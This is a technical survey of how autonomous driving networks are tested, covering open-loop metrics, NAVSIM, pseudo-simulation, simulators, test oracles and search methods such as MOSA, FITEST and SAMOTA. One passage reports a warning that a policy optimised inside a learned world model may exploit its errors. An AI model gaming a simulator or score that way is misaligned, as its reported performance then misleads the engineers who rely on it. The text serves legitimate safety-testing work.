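Most current end-to-end models plan a path for the next few seconds instead of giving a single steering angle. Their developers usually call offline and online testing open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. In benchmark studies, they tend to examine whether models with better open-loop scores drive better on average, whereas Ul Haq and colleagues wanted to know whether an offline test would reveal the scenarios in which a given network fails. Even with a perfect ranking of models, a tester wouldn't know which scenarios are dangerous for any one of them.

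The traditional open-loop score is the displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. It is a poor guide even to how models rank in closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which a simple network matched the best displacement errors on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road. Wang and colleagues also compared published results for seven models and found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score.

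A very high displacement error can still identify a model that drives badly. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports a comparison of five models in which AD-MLP had the highest error and also drove worst in closed loop. VAD had the lowest error, but UniAD drove best in closed loop.

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, carries out each four-second plan in a simple simulation and scores the result. The model gets no new images during those four seconds. The score is

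NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12,

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A plan that leaves the drivable area has a DAC of 0 and so scores 0 overall. A plan with full marks except for a progress score of 0.8 gets 11/12, or about 0.92.

Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For the eight models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is much higher than for displacement error. However, eight models is a small sample, and repeating a closed-loop run can change a model's score by about five points.

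The parts of the NAVSIM score differ in how well they predict the closed-loop driving score. Progress alone has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but the collision part has only 0.45. All eight models score between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so this part barely distinguishes them. The driving score also mixes safety with route completion, so the comparison doesn't show whether open-loop collisions predict closed-loop ones, which is what a safety tester would most like to know.

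SafeDrive, which has the best collision score, drops from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives too cautiously and collects penalties for slowness. But they also say that the Bench2Drive scoring they used leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports it separately. SafeDrive may run out of time or get stuck on some routes, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

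Results for successive versions of a single model are mixed. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular mathematical relationship within one family of models but not across families. *iPad* (2025) reports that, across 20 training checkpoints of a driving model, the overall open-loop score and the progress score rose with closed-loop performance, but the collision scores were negatively correlated with it. The paper suggests this may be because the other vehicles in the open-loop test follow their recorded paths and never react.

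*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists the lack of reactions to the model's actions as one of several structural causes of the difference between open-loop and closed-loop results. Open-loop tests also put the model only in situations that a human driver reached, and often penalise a sensible plan that differs from the human's. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns the planned path into steering and braking. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes plans that score well in open loop but are hard for a controller to follow. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites training as another cause, since a model that only imitates recordings gets no feedback about the consequences of its choices.

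There is less evidence about vision-language-action models. Wang and colleagues compared eight models, none of them of this type. For SimLingo, which connects language with driving actions, their data include only a closed-loop score. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of how developers refine driving models after initial training, treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they can't measure accumulated error or recovery. According to *LaWanle* (2026), developers trained two vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, using rule-based scores of planned paths as rewards. A high score of the same kind is then weaker evidence that the model drives well, because it was trained to raise that kind of score.

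### Pseudo-simulation

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before any model takes the test, they reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions. They then render what the cameras would see from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The test has two stages:

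1. The model plans four seconds of driving from the real recorded images. A simple simulation carries out the plan, with other vehicles that react to the car, and gives it a score s₁.
2. The model plans again from each of the rendered positions. The simulation scores these plans too, and a weighted average of their scores gives s₂.

The final score is s₁ × s₂. In the second stage, a position at distance d from the end of the model's first plan is weighted by exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ² = 0.1 by default. If d is in metres, a position 0.1 metres away counts more than three times as much as one 0.5 metres away. The second stage therefore mainly measures what the model does near where its first plan would have taken it. Some of these positions are off-centre, so the test can reveal a model that steers well only from the middle of the lane.

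Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners with pseudo-simulation and in eight-second closed-loop simulations. Pseudo-simulation accounted for 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test, and needed about a sixth as many interactions with the environment as closed-loop simulation. But the planners received the exact positions of all objects instead of camera images, so the result doesn't show that the rendered images are good enough for a camera-based model. The runs were also too short for small errors to build up much. At 30 km/h, a constant heading error of one degree would move a car only about 1.2 metres sideways in eight seconds.

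NAVSIM's second version uses this method. *LaWanle* points out that the model still receives only a view from somewhere nearby, never one that its own plan produced.

### Choosing the order of tests

Some components need little testing in the loop. For example, Ul Haq and colleagues consider offline testing sufficient for a network that only warns the driver, though even this case isn't quite open-loop, because a driver who brakes at the warning changes the next image. The pedestrian detector in the SMIRK braking system is similar until the brakes engage, because its output doesn't affect what the camera records before then. Engineers can count its misses on recorded sequences, but they need a simulation to check whether the car stops in time.

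For a network that steers, offline tests on real recordings are a sensible start. They take little enough time and computing to repeat after every training run, and a network with large errors isn't worth hours of simulation. Testers should look at the worst few seconds of each recording as well as the average, and include off-centre views. Codevilla and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Ul Haq and colleagues, found that offline results matched online driving better when the test data included images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. Testers should look more closely at a high error in a single scenario before rejecting the network, since the Donkey Car tests produced false alarms.

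If several versions remain, testers can use NAVSIM-style scores or pseudo-simulation to help choose which to simulate first. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with traffic that reacts.

Any safety requirement that depends on where the vehicle goes therefore needs online testing, even in scenarios that the network has passed offline. In the 2021 study, skipping those scenarios would have hidden 150 of the 224 online failures. Closed-loop scores also need careful interpretation because they depend on the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues note that the same model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under one set of Bench2Drive rules and 73.86 under another. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether comfort limits fitted to recordings of expert drivers still measure comfort in a closed-loop benchmark. Results are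 more reliable when testers check each requirement separately in the simulation log, as with the six for TransFuser.

The method of Stocco and colleagues helps diagnose online failures. If the steering error was large in the last seconds before the car left its lane, the developers can add the images from those seconds to the offline test set, with corrected steering angles, and check the next version of the network on them within minutes. If the error was small throughout, small errors may have accumulated or the controller may be at fault, and only another online run will show whether the developers have fixed the problem.

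## Building the simulated test loop

Before starting a search, the tester has to describe the scenarios that could occur, choose a simulator, limit what the search can change, and write a test oracle, which is a program that checks whether a run violated a requirement. A mistake in any of these steps can produce failures that would never happen on a road or hide failures that would.

### The domain model

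A domain model lists the objects in a scenario, their attributes and the values each attribute may take. In the 2021 study of steering networks, Ul Haq and colleagues grouped 32 attributes under four objects: road, vehicle, weather and environment. The weather type, for example, can be sunny, rainy or snowy. A scenario is a list of 32 values, one for each attribute, from which the simulator calculates the paths of the other vehicles and the pedestrians.

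Some combinations make no sense, so the model also contains constraints, which the researchers wrote in OCL, a formal language. One leaves the "weather condition" attribute empty on sunny days. Another caps the vehicle's speed at 20 km/h on steep, curved roads. In their Pylot study, Ul Haq and colleagues also ruled out scenarios on a "straight" road whose starting point lies on a bend. Every constraint removes tests, some of which may matter. The speed cap, for example, excludes tests of how a network steers when a car takes a steep bend at 40 km/h.

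The researchers based the 32 attributes on what they saw in Udacity's real test video, which shows only sunny weather, and on what the PreScan simulator let them configure. A domain model built this way leaves out whatever the simulator can't produce, so testers should compare it with the operational design domain item by item. For example, if the system is meant to work in low winter sun but the simulator has no glare, the tests won't show whether the system can handle glare.

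### Scenario levels and languages

A list of attribute values can describe a setting well, but it doesn't capture a manoeuvre like overtaking well, because overtaking is a sequence of events between two vehicles. In *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of description, which they trace to the PEGASUS project. The overtaking example below adapts theirs, with invented speeds.

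| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | a description in ordinary language | A car overtakes a slower one and returns to its lane. |
| Abstract | a formal statement of what must happen | Car 1 starts behind car 2 in the same lane, moves one lane to the left, passes, and ends ahead of car 2 in car 2's lane. |
| Logical | parameters with ranges | Starting gap 10–20 m, final gap 5–10 m, speed of car 2 50–70 km/h. |
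| Concrete | one value for every parameter | Starting gap 14 m, final gap 7 m, speed of car 2 60 km/h. |

Many authors leave out the abstract level. A simulator can run only concrete scenarios, so a search typically picks values from the ranges of a logical scenario, and each set of values is one test case.

Scenario languages let testers write these descriptions in a form that software can process. OpenSCENARIO XML, from the standards body ASAM, describes concrete scenarios. In Scenic, the tester writes probability distributions, and each draw from them gives a new scenario. Both work with CARLA, and both require the tester to specify how the scenario unfolds. OpenSCENARIO DSL describes abstract scenarios, in which the tester states only what should happen and other software has to find movements that fit.

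Bartocci and colleagues built RoadLogic for that task because they knew of no open-source tool that did it. RoadLogic turns the description into a state machine, and a logic solver finds a suitable order of manoeuvres. A motion planner then works out drivable paths, and a monitor checks whether the run matches the description. They report that this takes minutes. RoadLogic runs in CommonRoad, a framework for testing motion planners, so testing a camera-based network would require another simulator to render the images.

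The monitor is useful even to testers who write their scenarios by hand, because the system under test can prevent the planned situation from occurring. Suppose another car is meant to cut in 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle slows down early, the gap may be 25 metres by the time the other car changes lane. Slowing down may have been right, but the run hasn't tested a close cut-in, and the tester shouldn't count it as one.

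### What simulators model

A driving simulator has to model how the vehicle moves, what its sensors record and how other road users behave. CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine, has hand-built towns with vehicles, pedestrians, weather and simulated sensors, including cameras and laser scanners. PreScan combines physical models of vehicles and their sensors. BeamNG.tech comes from a driving game and models each vehicle as a network of masses and springs that can bend and break. It suits tests in which suspension and grip matter. For drones, Gazebo can simulate rotor thrust, wind and sensors, and connects to the autopilot software that flies real drones. Robotics researchers often use MuJoCo, which computes the contact forces between a gripper and the objects it handles.

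More detail makes each run slower, so testers should add it where the requirement depends on it. Testing whether a car stays in lane on ice requires a good tyre model, and testing whether it detects a pedestrian at dusk requires good images. *REAP* (2026), a paper on visual realism that proposes another simulator for automated parking, describes CARLA's vehicle dynamics as robust but its hand-modelled graphics as noticeably different from real images. That difference matters most for camera-based systems, and it affects some networks more than others. In the 2021 study, Chauffeur often made larger errors on PreScan's images than on comparable real ones, while Autumn and Komanda mostly did not.

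Testers also need to know which parts of a simulator the developers used to train the system. Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser in only one of CARLA's default towns, Town05, because its developers had trained it on all the others.

### Perception error models and hardware in the loop

Engineers can sometimes test the planning software without images. A perception error model replaces the sensors and the perception network with a computationally lightweight program that takes the true state of the scene and returns what the network would probably have reported. If W is the true list of objects, S the sensors and P the perception software, the model approximates P(S(W)) by W + E, where E is the error. The error might shift a pedestrian by 40 cm or remove her from the list for half a second. The planner then reacts to the altered list as it would to the real network's output.

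The usefulness of such a model depends on how realistic its errors are. Detection is worse for objects that are distant, small or behind obstacles, and errors persist from one image to the next. If an error model for SMIRK drew each miss independently, it would leave out the worst case, in which the network never recognises certain people.

Error models work best for testing a separate planner over thousands of runs, for example to find rare combinations of errors that end in a collision. They can't reveal new weaknesses in the perception network, and they don't work for an end-to-end network, which has no list of objects to alter.

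Hardware-in-the-loop testing makes the simulation more realistic. Engineers connect the real control unit to a simulated vehicle and feed it the electrical signals that real sensors would send. This can reveal faults in timing and electronics that a software simulation misses. Many software simulators can pause until the network produces its command, so they can hide delays that would matter on the car's own computer. If each command arrives 50 milliseconds later than in the software test, a car travelling at 70 km/h covers almost another metre before it responds.

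The control unit runs in real time, so a two-minute drive takes two minutes to test, and each test bench runs only one drive at a time. It therefore makes sense to search in software and then repeat a few scenarios on the hardware, including those in which the system only just met a requirement.

### Simulators learned from data

Building simulated towns by hand is laborious, and developers now also use machine learning to build simulators from recordings. In one method, neural reconstruction, software fits a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, called 3D Gaussians, to the camera images from a real drive and can then render the scene from other positions. *Instant NuRec* (2026) presents a model that reconstructs a scene in a single pass instead of optimising each one separately. Its makers report 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation per recording, with some loss of quality.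 The reconstructed scene loads directly into AlpaSim, a closed-loop driving simulator.

Reconstruction can also supply just the images. For *Cam2Sim* (2026), researchers drove an automated car along 450 metres of a residential street in Munich and rebuilt the street in CARLA. They compared the real drive with two simulated versions, one with CARLA's own graphics and one with camera images rendered from Gaussians. In general, reconstructed views become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded route, which is a drawback when testing whether the car leaves its lane.

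The other method uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what the sensors will record next, given the scene so far and the vehicle's actions. Waymo (2026) introduced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and says it generates camera and laser images in real time. One demonstration begins with a real event and continues with generated images as the car evades a wrong-way vehicle. A Waymo spokeswoman quoted by TTNews said the model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never observed. These are the company's own claims, and predictions are hardest to check in rare situations.

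Some systems use a neural network only to generate images. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes DriveArena, in which a traffic manager moves the vehicles, a generative model produces the camera images, and the driving system returns a planned path. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), OmniDreams generates sensor data inside AlpaSim, which handles the traffic and physics. This division makes it much easier to write an oracle, because the traffic manager tracks every vehicle's position. A world model that outputs only video has no record of these positions. WorldGym evaluates robots in generated video and uses a vision-language model to score the result, so its oracle is also a neural network that can be wrong.

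In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested DriveArena from the outside. They requested 360 drives with two planners, two run lengths and six prompts, and counted 304 as fully realised and 56 as partly realised. On a different set of routes, 74 of 80 requests were fully realised. These counts measure how often the simulator delivered the requested drive, not whether the planners would behave the same way on a real road. In other collections of runs, they found that dangerous-looking events included artefacts as well as genuine failures, so a tester can't count every generated crash as a failure.

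*PrimeSim* (2026) ran eight robot control policies from the same 300 starting situations in its world model and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. Both ranked the policies in the same order, and their success rates for each policy differed by at most 7 percentage points. Another world model underestimated the three best policies' success rates by 12 to 18 points. Since LIBERO is itself a simulator, the experiment doesn't show how well the world model predicts the behaviour of physical robots. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a reliable evaluation needs agreement with real outcomes and predictions that faithfully follow the robot's actions, as well as good images.

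Searching for violations demands more of a learned simulator than ranking policies does. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists typical errors, such as objects that vanish, teleport or pass through each other, and warns that a policy optimised inside a world model may exploit them. The same should apply to a search algorithm. If the simulator makes a pedestrian suddenly appear in front of the car and this produces a high degree of violation, the search will look for more situations like it. For now, the hybrid systems look like the safer choice for this kind of testing.

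### Limits on what the search may change

In the TransFuser study, the search could make one of these changes at each simulation step, or none.

| Element | Range | Change per step |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle of the vehicle in front | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Steering of the vehicle in front | −1 to 1 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.3 to 1.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Pedestrian's direction, on each axis | −1 to 1 | 0.1 |
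| Weather, from clear to thunderstorm | 0 to 100 | 2.5 |
| Fog | 0 to 100 | 2.5 |
| Position of the light source | −30° to 120° | 2.5° |

Each run began in sunshine, with the vehicle in front 10 metres away and the pedestrians 20 metres away on a footpath. Ul Haq and colleagues kept the changes small so that the scenarios would remain physically possible, though not necessarily likely. For example, a vehicle could leave its lane and return because its driver is incapacitated.

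Whether a change is small also depends on how long a step lasts. The light source takes 60 steps to cross its whole range, so at 20 steps a second the sun could rise, pass overhead and begin to set within three seconds. Setting limits per second of simulated time, rather than per step, avoids this problem and keeps the limits valid if the step length changes.

The ranges matter as much as the steps. The pedestrian's top speed is 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, so these tests can't show how TransFuser handles a child who runs into the road.

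Some violations don't reveal a fault in the system under test. If a pedestrian walks into a stationary car, the test records a collision that no driver could have prevented. Ul Haq and colleagues wrote constraints by hand to exclude such trivial cases. One such constraint can be calculated from simple mechanics. A car travelling at 36 km/h that reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 11 metres to stop, so the search shouldn't let a pedestrian step out any closer than that. At 72 km/h, the distance is 35 metres. The rule therefore has to use the car's actual speed and position, which depend on what the system does during the run. If the tester fixes the whole scenario beforehand, the rule can only filter out trivial violations after the run.

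Strict constraints on test scenarios can exclude real failures. For example, excluding every scenario in which a pedestrian walks into the side of the car would also exclude those in which the pedestrian touches the car because it passed ten centimetres from the kerb.

Running the system without interference first is also worthwhile. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the TransFuser experiment and began by checking that the car completed all three routes without a violation. If it hadn't, they couldn't have told whether later failures came from the changes in the environment or from a faulty installation.

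### Oracles that miss or invent violations

A collision oracle can use the simulator's collision sensor or the distance between objects. In principle, a sensor report and a distance of zero mean the same thing, but Giamattei and colleagues found that they can differ greatly. They ran a random test generator with each oracle in four-hour sessions. On the left-turn route, the sensor-based oracle recorded an average of 9.2 collisions with the vehicle in front per session, while the distance-based oracle recorded none. In most of the collisions that the sensors reported, the logged distance came close to zero without reaching it. The choice of oracle alone was enough to change the outcome of a published comparison of search methods.

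The logged distance between two cars can stay above zero even when they collide, because the simulator records their positions only at intervals. If the gap between them closes at 10 m/s and the simulator logs positions 20 times a second, the gap shrinks by half a metre between entries. The last entry before the impact might show 30 cm, and by the next one the cars may have bounced apart. Raising the threshold to 30 cm would catch this collision but would also count some near misses as collisions. An oracle that tracks only the vehicle in front also misses crashes with vehicles coming from the side.

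Collision sensors, like the yes/no score for traffic lights, can't guide a search. They may also report harmless contact with a kerb, or count one crash several times if the vehicles touch in successive steps. It is usually best to use the sensor to detect collisions and the distance to measure the degree of violation, setting the distance to zero whenever the sensor reports contact.

A temporal-logic monitor computes a robustness value from the logged signals, so faults in those signals can make the value wrong. If the log contains one position per second, a car that crosses the lane marking for half a second may appear to have stayed in its lane. At a junction, where several lanes overlap, the nearest lane centre can switch from one lane to another. The measured offset then jumps by a metre or more even though the car has driven smoothly, and the monitor reports a false violation.

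Testers can check an oracle with staged runs whose outcome they know. They can drive the car slowly into a parked vehicle, brush a pedestrian with a mirror, stop just before a red light and drive correctly through a complicated junction. If the oracle judges any of these runs wrongly, testers should correct it before the search begins. They can also log both the sensor output and the distance, and inspect any run where the two disagree.

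### What a four-hour budget allows

In the TransFuser study, a run took five minutes on average and each search had four hours, enough for 48 runs on one machine. If the tester splits those runs equally among six requirements, each tested separately, each requirement gets eight.

Suppose one random scenario in 20 violates a particular requirement. Eight runs then have a 34% chance of revealing at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁸), whereas 48 runs have a 91% chance. Checking all six requirements in each run gives every requirement 48 runs instead of eight, and adds almost no work once the simulation is finished. But even 48 runs have less than a 5% chance of revealing a violation that occurs in one scenario in 1,000, so the tester needs a search that finds such violations more often than random sampling does.

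Loading time and repeated runs reduce these numbers. If loading the map adds a minute to each run, only 40 runs fit into four hours. If identical runs give different results and the tester repeats each scenario three times, the original 48 runs cover only 16 scenarios. Comparing search methods takes far longer, because the methods involve chance and each has to be run repeatedly. Giamattei and colleagues ran three test generators 20 times on each of three routes, for four hours each time, which adds up to 720 hours, or 30 days on one machine.

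If the system has a separate planner, a faster simulator can let the tester try more scenarios in the same time. A perception error model that takes ten seconds per run can cover 360 scenarios in one hour. The remaining three hours allow 36 full simulations, which the tester can use for the scenarios with the highest degrees of violation. A few of the 36 should still go to scenarios that looked harmless, since the error model may not capture what makes them dangerous.

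## Searching for violations with scenarios fixed before the run

With 48 runs in a four-hour limit, the tester has to choose scenarios carefully. One family of methods represents a scenario as a list of numbers, all fixed before the run starts. Other cars and pedestrians move during the run, but they follow a preset plan. After each run, the search program uses the degree of violation of each requirement to choose the next scenario.

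### Random search

Random search draws a scenario's numbers from their permitted ranges without using earlier scores to choose them, then runs the scenario. In their Pylot study, Ul Haq and colleagues gave random search an archive that keeps the best scenario found so far for each requirement, so it returns a set of tests, as the more sophisticated methods do.

Random search takes minutes to write, and its runs can be split across any number of machines. The average number of runs needed to find a violation depends only on how common violations are. At five minutes per run, a violation that occurs in one scenario in 1,000 takes about 83 hours to find on average on one machine.

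Randomly drawn scenarios tend to bunch together and leave gaps, but two methods can spread them more evenly with little computation. Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are scenarios and uses every slice once, so 20 scenarios with speeds between 20 and 60 km/h include exactly one in each 2 km/h band. Adaptive random generation draws several candidates and picks the one least like those already chosen. Neither method uses the scores, and more elaborate methods often use one of them to choose their first scenarios.

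A search method is worth its complexity only if it outperforms random search in the same simulation time. Even two respected algorithms failed to do this on Pylot.

### Falsification

In falsification, the tester writes the requirement as a temporal-logic formula, and an optimisation program searches for the scenario with the lowest robustness. Suppose the car must stay at least 2 m from a pedestrian. In the first run, the pedestrian starts to cross when the car is 30 m away, and the smallest gap is 5 m, so the robustness is 5 − 2 = 3. The program then tries starting distances of 28 and 32 m, gets robustness values of 2.4 and 3.5, and continues from 28 m because its value is lower. If the robustness reaches −0.3 at 22 m, the program has found a violation and can stop.

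A program that accepts only changes that lower the robustness can get stuck at a scenario where the robustness is still positive but every small change raises it. Falsification tools therefore restart from other scenarios or sometimes accept a change that raises the robustness.

Many cyber-physical systems take inputs that vary throughout the run, such as the position of an accelerator pedal. Ling and Menzies (2023), in *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models*, give the example of a ten-second simulation with one-millisecond steps, which needs 10,001 values for each input. Their program chooses values only at a few control points and fills in the rest. With control points at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds and each value held until the next point, the search adjusts five numbers per input. But it can't produce a half-second tap on the brake, so the spacing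 of the control points limits which failures it can find.

Ul Haq and colleagues describe Sim-ATAV, a framework by Tuncali and colleagues that combines falsification with combinatorial test selection to test cars with machine-learning components. Falsification suits cases where one requirement matters most. With six requirements, the tester can either join them into one formula, which risks the masking described earlier, or divide the budget among six searches.

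### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search works on a group of scenarios, called a population, and improves it over successive rounds, called generations. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, use it to test how Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, brakes for a pedestrian. Each scenario consists of three numbers: the car's target speed, the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross, and the pedestrian's speed. The program starts with 20 scenarios from a Latin hypercube and then repeats four operations:

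1. Selection: it compares scenarios in small groups and makes the best one in each group a parent.
2. Crossover: it combines the numbers of two parents into new scenarios.
3. Mutation: it shifts some of the new numbers slightly.
4. Survival: it simulates the new scenarios and keeps the best of the old and new ones as the next generation.

Crossover helps when two parents are dangerous for different reasons, but it can also turn two sensible scenarios into a pointless one. Suppose that in one parent a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, and in the other the car is travelling at 36 km/h and the pedestrian is 15 m ahead. With half a second of reaction time and braking at 8 m/s², the cars need 19 and 11 m to stop, so both can avoid the collision. A child that takes its speed from the first parent and its distance from the second has a car at 50 km/h with only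 15 m to stop, and no driver could avoid that crash. The program therefore has to check the constraints on every new scenario as well as on the first population.

Evolutionary search also takes time. With full simulation, Sorokin and colleagues ran an average of 360 tests in three hours, enough for 18 generations of 20 tests each. On Pylot, where one scenario takes five to ten minutes, three hours would allow at most 36 tests.

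### Selecting for six requirements at once

An evolutionary search with one score keeps the highest-scoring scenarios. With several scores, it usually discards dominated scenarios. A scenario dominates another if it scores at least as high on every requirement and higher on at least one.

This rule eliminates fewer scenarios as requirements are added. With two independent requirements, the chance that one of two random scenarios dominates the other is 1/2. With six, it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so hardly any scenarios are eliminated and the search has little guidance. *Many Independent Objective (MIO) Algorithm for Test Suite Generation* states that ordinary multi-objective algorithms can start to struggle at four or five objectives.

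The rule also rewards compromises, which testers don't need. In this invented example, a score above 1 is a violation.

| Scenario | Lane | Pedestrian | Vehicle ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

No scenario dominates another, so the usual rule treats all four as equally good. Averaging would rank B level with C and ahead of A and D, even though B is not close to violating any requirement. A tester would want to store C as a finished test, keep A and D because the car nearly leaves the lane in A and nearly hits the vehicle ahead in D, and drop B.

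### MOSA and FITEST

The Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA) makes that choice automatically. Panichella, Kifetew and Tonella, in *Reformulating Branch Coverage as a Many-Objective Optimization Problem*, designed it for ordinary programs, where each objective is to make the program take one particular branch, such as the "else" part of an if-statement. For a driving system, each objective is to violate one requirement. The algorithm then works as follows:

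1. Mark every requirement as open and start with an empty archive and a few random scenarios, typically one per requirement.
2. Create new scenarios by crossover and mutation.
3. Simulate them and score each one on all requirements.
4. If a scenario violates an open requirement, store it in the archive and close that requirement. If a later scenario violates a closed requirement more severely, store that one instead.
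5. Choose the next generation from the old and new scenarios, giving priority to the best one for each open requirement.
6. Go back to step 2 until the time is up. The archive is the test suite.

FITEST (Feature Interaction Testing) changes two of these steps. It uses adaptive random generation to make the first scenarios more varied, and it shrinks the population as requirements close. In the example above, C closes the pedestrian requirement, so FITEST can continue with only A and D, whereas MOSA fills the third place with another scenario. The smaller population saves substantial time when simulations are slow. Researchers also use MOSA and FITEST as baselines for reinforcement learning, which changes the environment during the run.

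Neither algorithm can detect when a requirement is impossible to violate. Both keep searching for a violation and keep the scenario that comes closest in the population until the run ends. This wastes fewer simulations than a separate search for that requirement would, because each simulation also helps the search for violations of the other requirements.

*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced FITEST, which searches for failures caused by interactions between features. SafeDrive, a partial self-driving system from the company IEE, has four features that can send conflicting commands. For example, cruise control may command the car to accelerate while pedestrian protection commands it to brake, and an integration component has to resolve the conflict. The search varied nine inputs,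 including the speeds of the cars, the pedestrian's starting position and the density of the fog.

FITEST scored each run by how close it came to breaking a safety requirement, whether it exercised each branch of the integration component, and whether one feature overrode another in a dangerous way. It found an average of 5.9 and 7.2 undesired interactions in two versions of SafeDrive, and IEE's engineers confirmed that these were real faults they hadn't known about. Combining the objectives revealed more than twice as many interactions as using only branches or only safety requirements. This gain came from better scoring, so a tester whose search finds nothing might look at the scoring before changing the algorithm.

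### SAMOTA

SAMOTA (Surrogate-Assisted Many-Objective Testing Approach) replaces most simulations with predictions. A surrogate model learns from finished runs to predict how severely a new scenario would violate the safety requirements, which takes far less time than simulating it. Ul Haq and colleagues use these predictions to evolve scenarios over many generations and simulate only the few candidates that look most useful.

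SAMOTA starts like FITEST, with varied scenarios that it simulates and stores in a database. It then alternates between two kinds of search.

The global search looks for promising regions across the whole space of scenarios. For each open requirement, SAMOTA trains a surrogate on the whole database and runs an evolutionary search on its predictions. It then returns the candidate with the highest predicted violation and the one with the most uncertain prediction. The uncertain candidate may be harmless, but simulating it adds data where the surrogate's predictions are least certain. With six open requirements, this step runs at most 12 simulations.

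The local search then refines the best scenarios found so far. For each open requirement, SAMOTA takes the top 20% of the scenarios in the database and sorts them into clusters of at least five using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points. It trains a separate surrogate on each cluster, searches with it for up to 200 generations and simulates the best candidate. Separate surrogates are useful because a car might come close to pedestrians both in rain at a junction and at dusk on a straight road, and a single model fitted to both groups would be inaccurate in each.

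After each search, the new results go into the database, so the next surrogates are trained on more data. At five minutes per simulation, one full cycle with six open requirements can take an hour and a half, so few cycles fit in a two-hour session.

### How SAMOTA weights its models

Each global surrogate combines three models. Kriging predicts a score from the scores of similar scenarios, polynomial regression fits a smooth curve, and a radial basis function network is a small neural network that adds up bell-shaped bumps. The combined prediction is a weighted sum, and model i out of k has the weight

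wᵢ = (E − eᵢ) / ((k − 1)·E),

where eᵢ is the model's training error and E is the sum of all the errors. If the errors are 1, 2 and 3, then E is 6 and the weights are 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12. The uncertainty is the largest difference between any two of the predictions. If the three models predict 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, the combined prediction is (5 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.5)/12 = 0.525, and the uncertainty is 0.3.

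The formula reduces the weight of inaccurate models only mildly. In this example, the worst model has three times the error of the best one and still gets three fifths as much weight. The weights also depend on which scenarios the tester uses to measure the error. Kriging can reproduce its training data almost exactly, so if the tester measures the error on those same scenarios, Kriging will get nearly the maximum weight of one half, however badly it predicts new ones. Errors on scenarios held back from training are a safer basis for the weights.

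### Results on Pylot

Ul Haq and colleagues tested Pylot in CARLA against six requirements similar to those for TransFuser. They first compared ways of building the local surrogates. Using one model per cluster worked clearly better than using a single model for all top scenarios, with all three model types. The differences between the types were not significant, and they chose the radial basis function network.

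They then ran random search, MOSA, FITEST and two versions of SAMOTA for two hours each, and repeated this 20 times. One version of SAMOTA started with an empty database and the other with 587 scenarios already simulated. All the experiments together took more than 300 computing hours. They measured the share of the six requirements for which each method found a violation.

The next table gives effect sizes. A value of 0.81 means that the method in that row does better in 81% of random pairs of sessions, counting each tie as half.

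| | against random search | against MOSA | against FITEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOTA, empty database | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| SAMOTA, 587 earlier results | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MOSA | 0.56 | – | 0.53 |
| FITEST | 0.52 | 0.47 | – |

Both versions of SAMOTA were significantly better than the other three methods. MOSA and FITEST were not significantly better than random search. They completed only about five generations in two hours, too few to improve a population much. SAMOTA completed more than 800 in the same time, nearly all of them using predicted scores.

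The absolute results are more modest than the effect sizes suggest. The paper plots the average share of violated requirements over time on a scale that ends at 0.40, so even the best method found violations of fewer than three of the six requirements on average. Some requirements may be impossible to violate in these scenarios.

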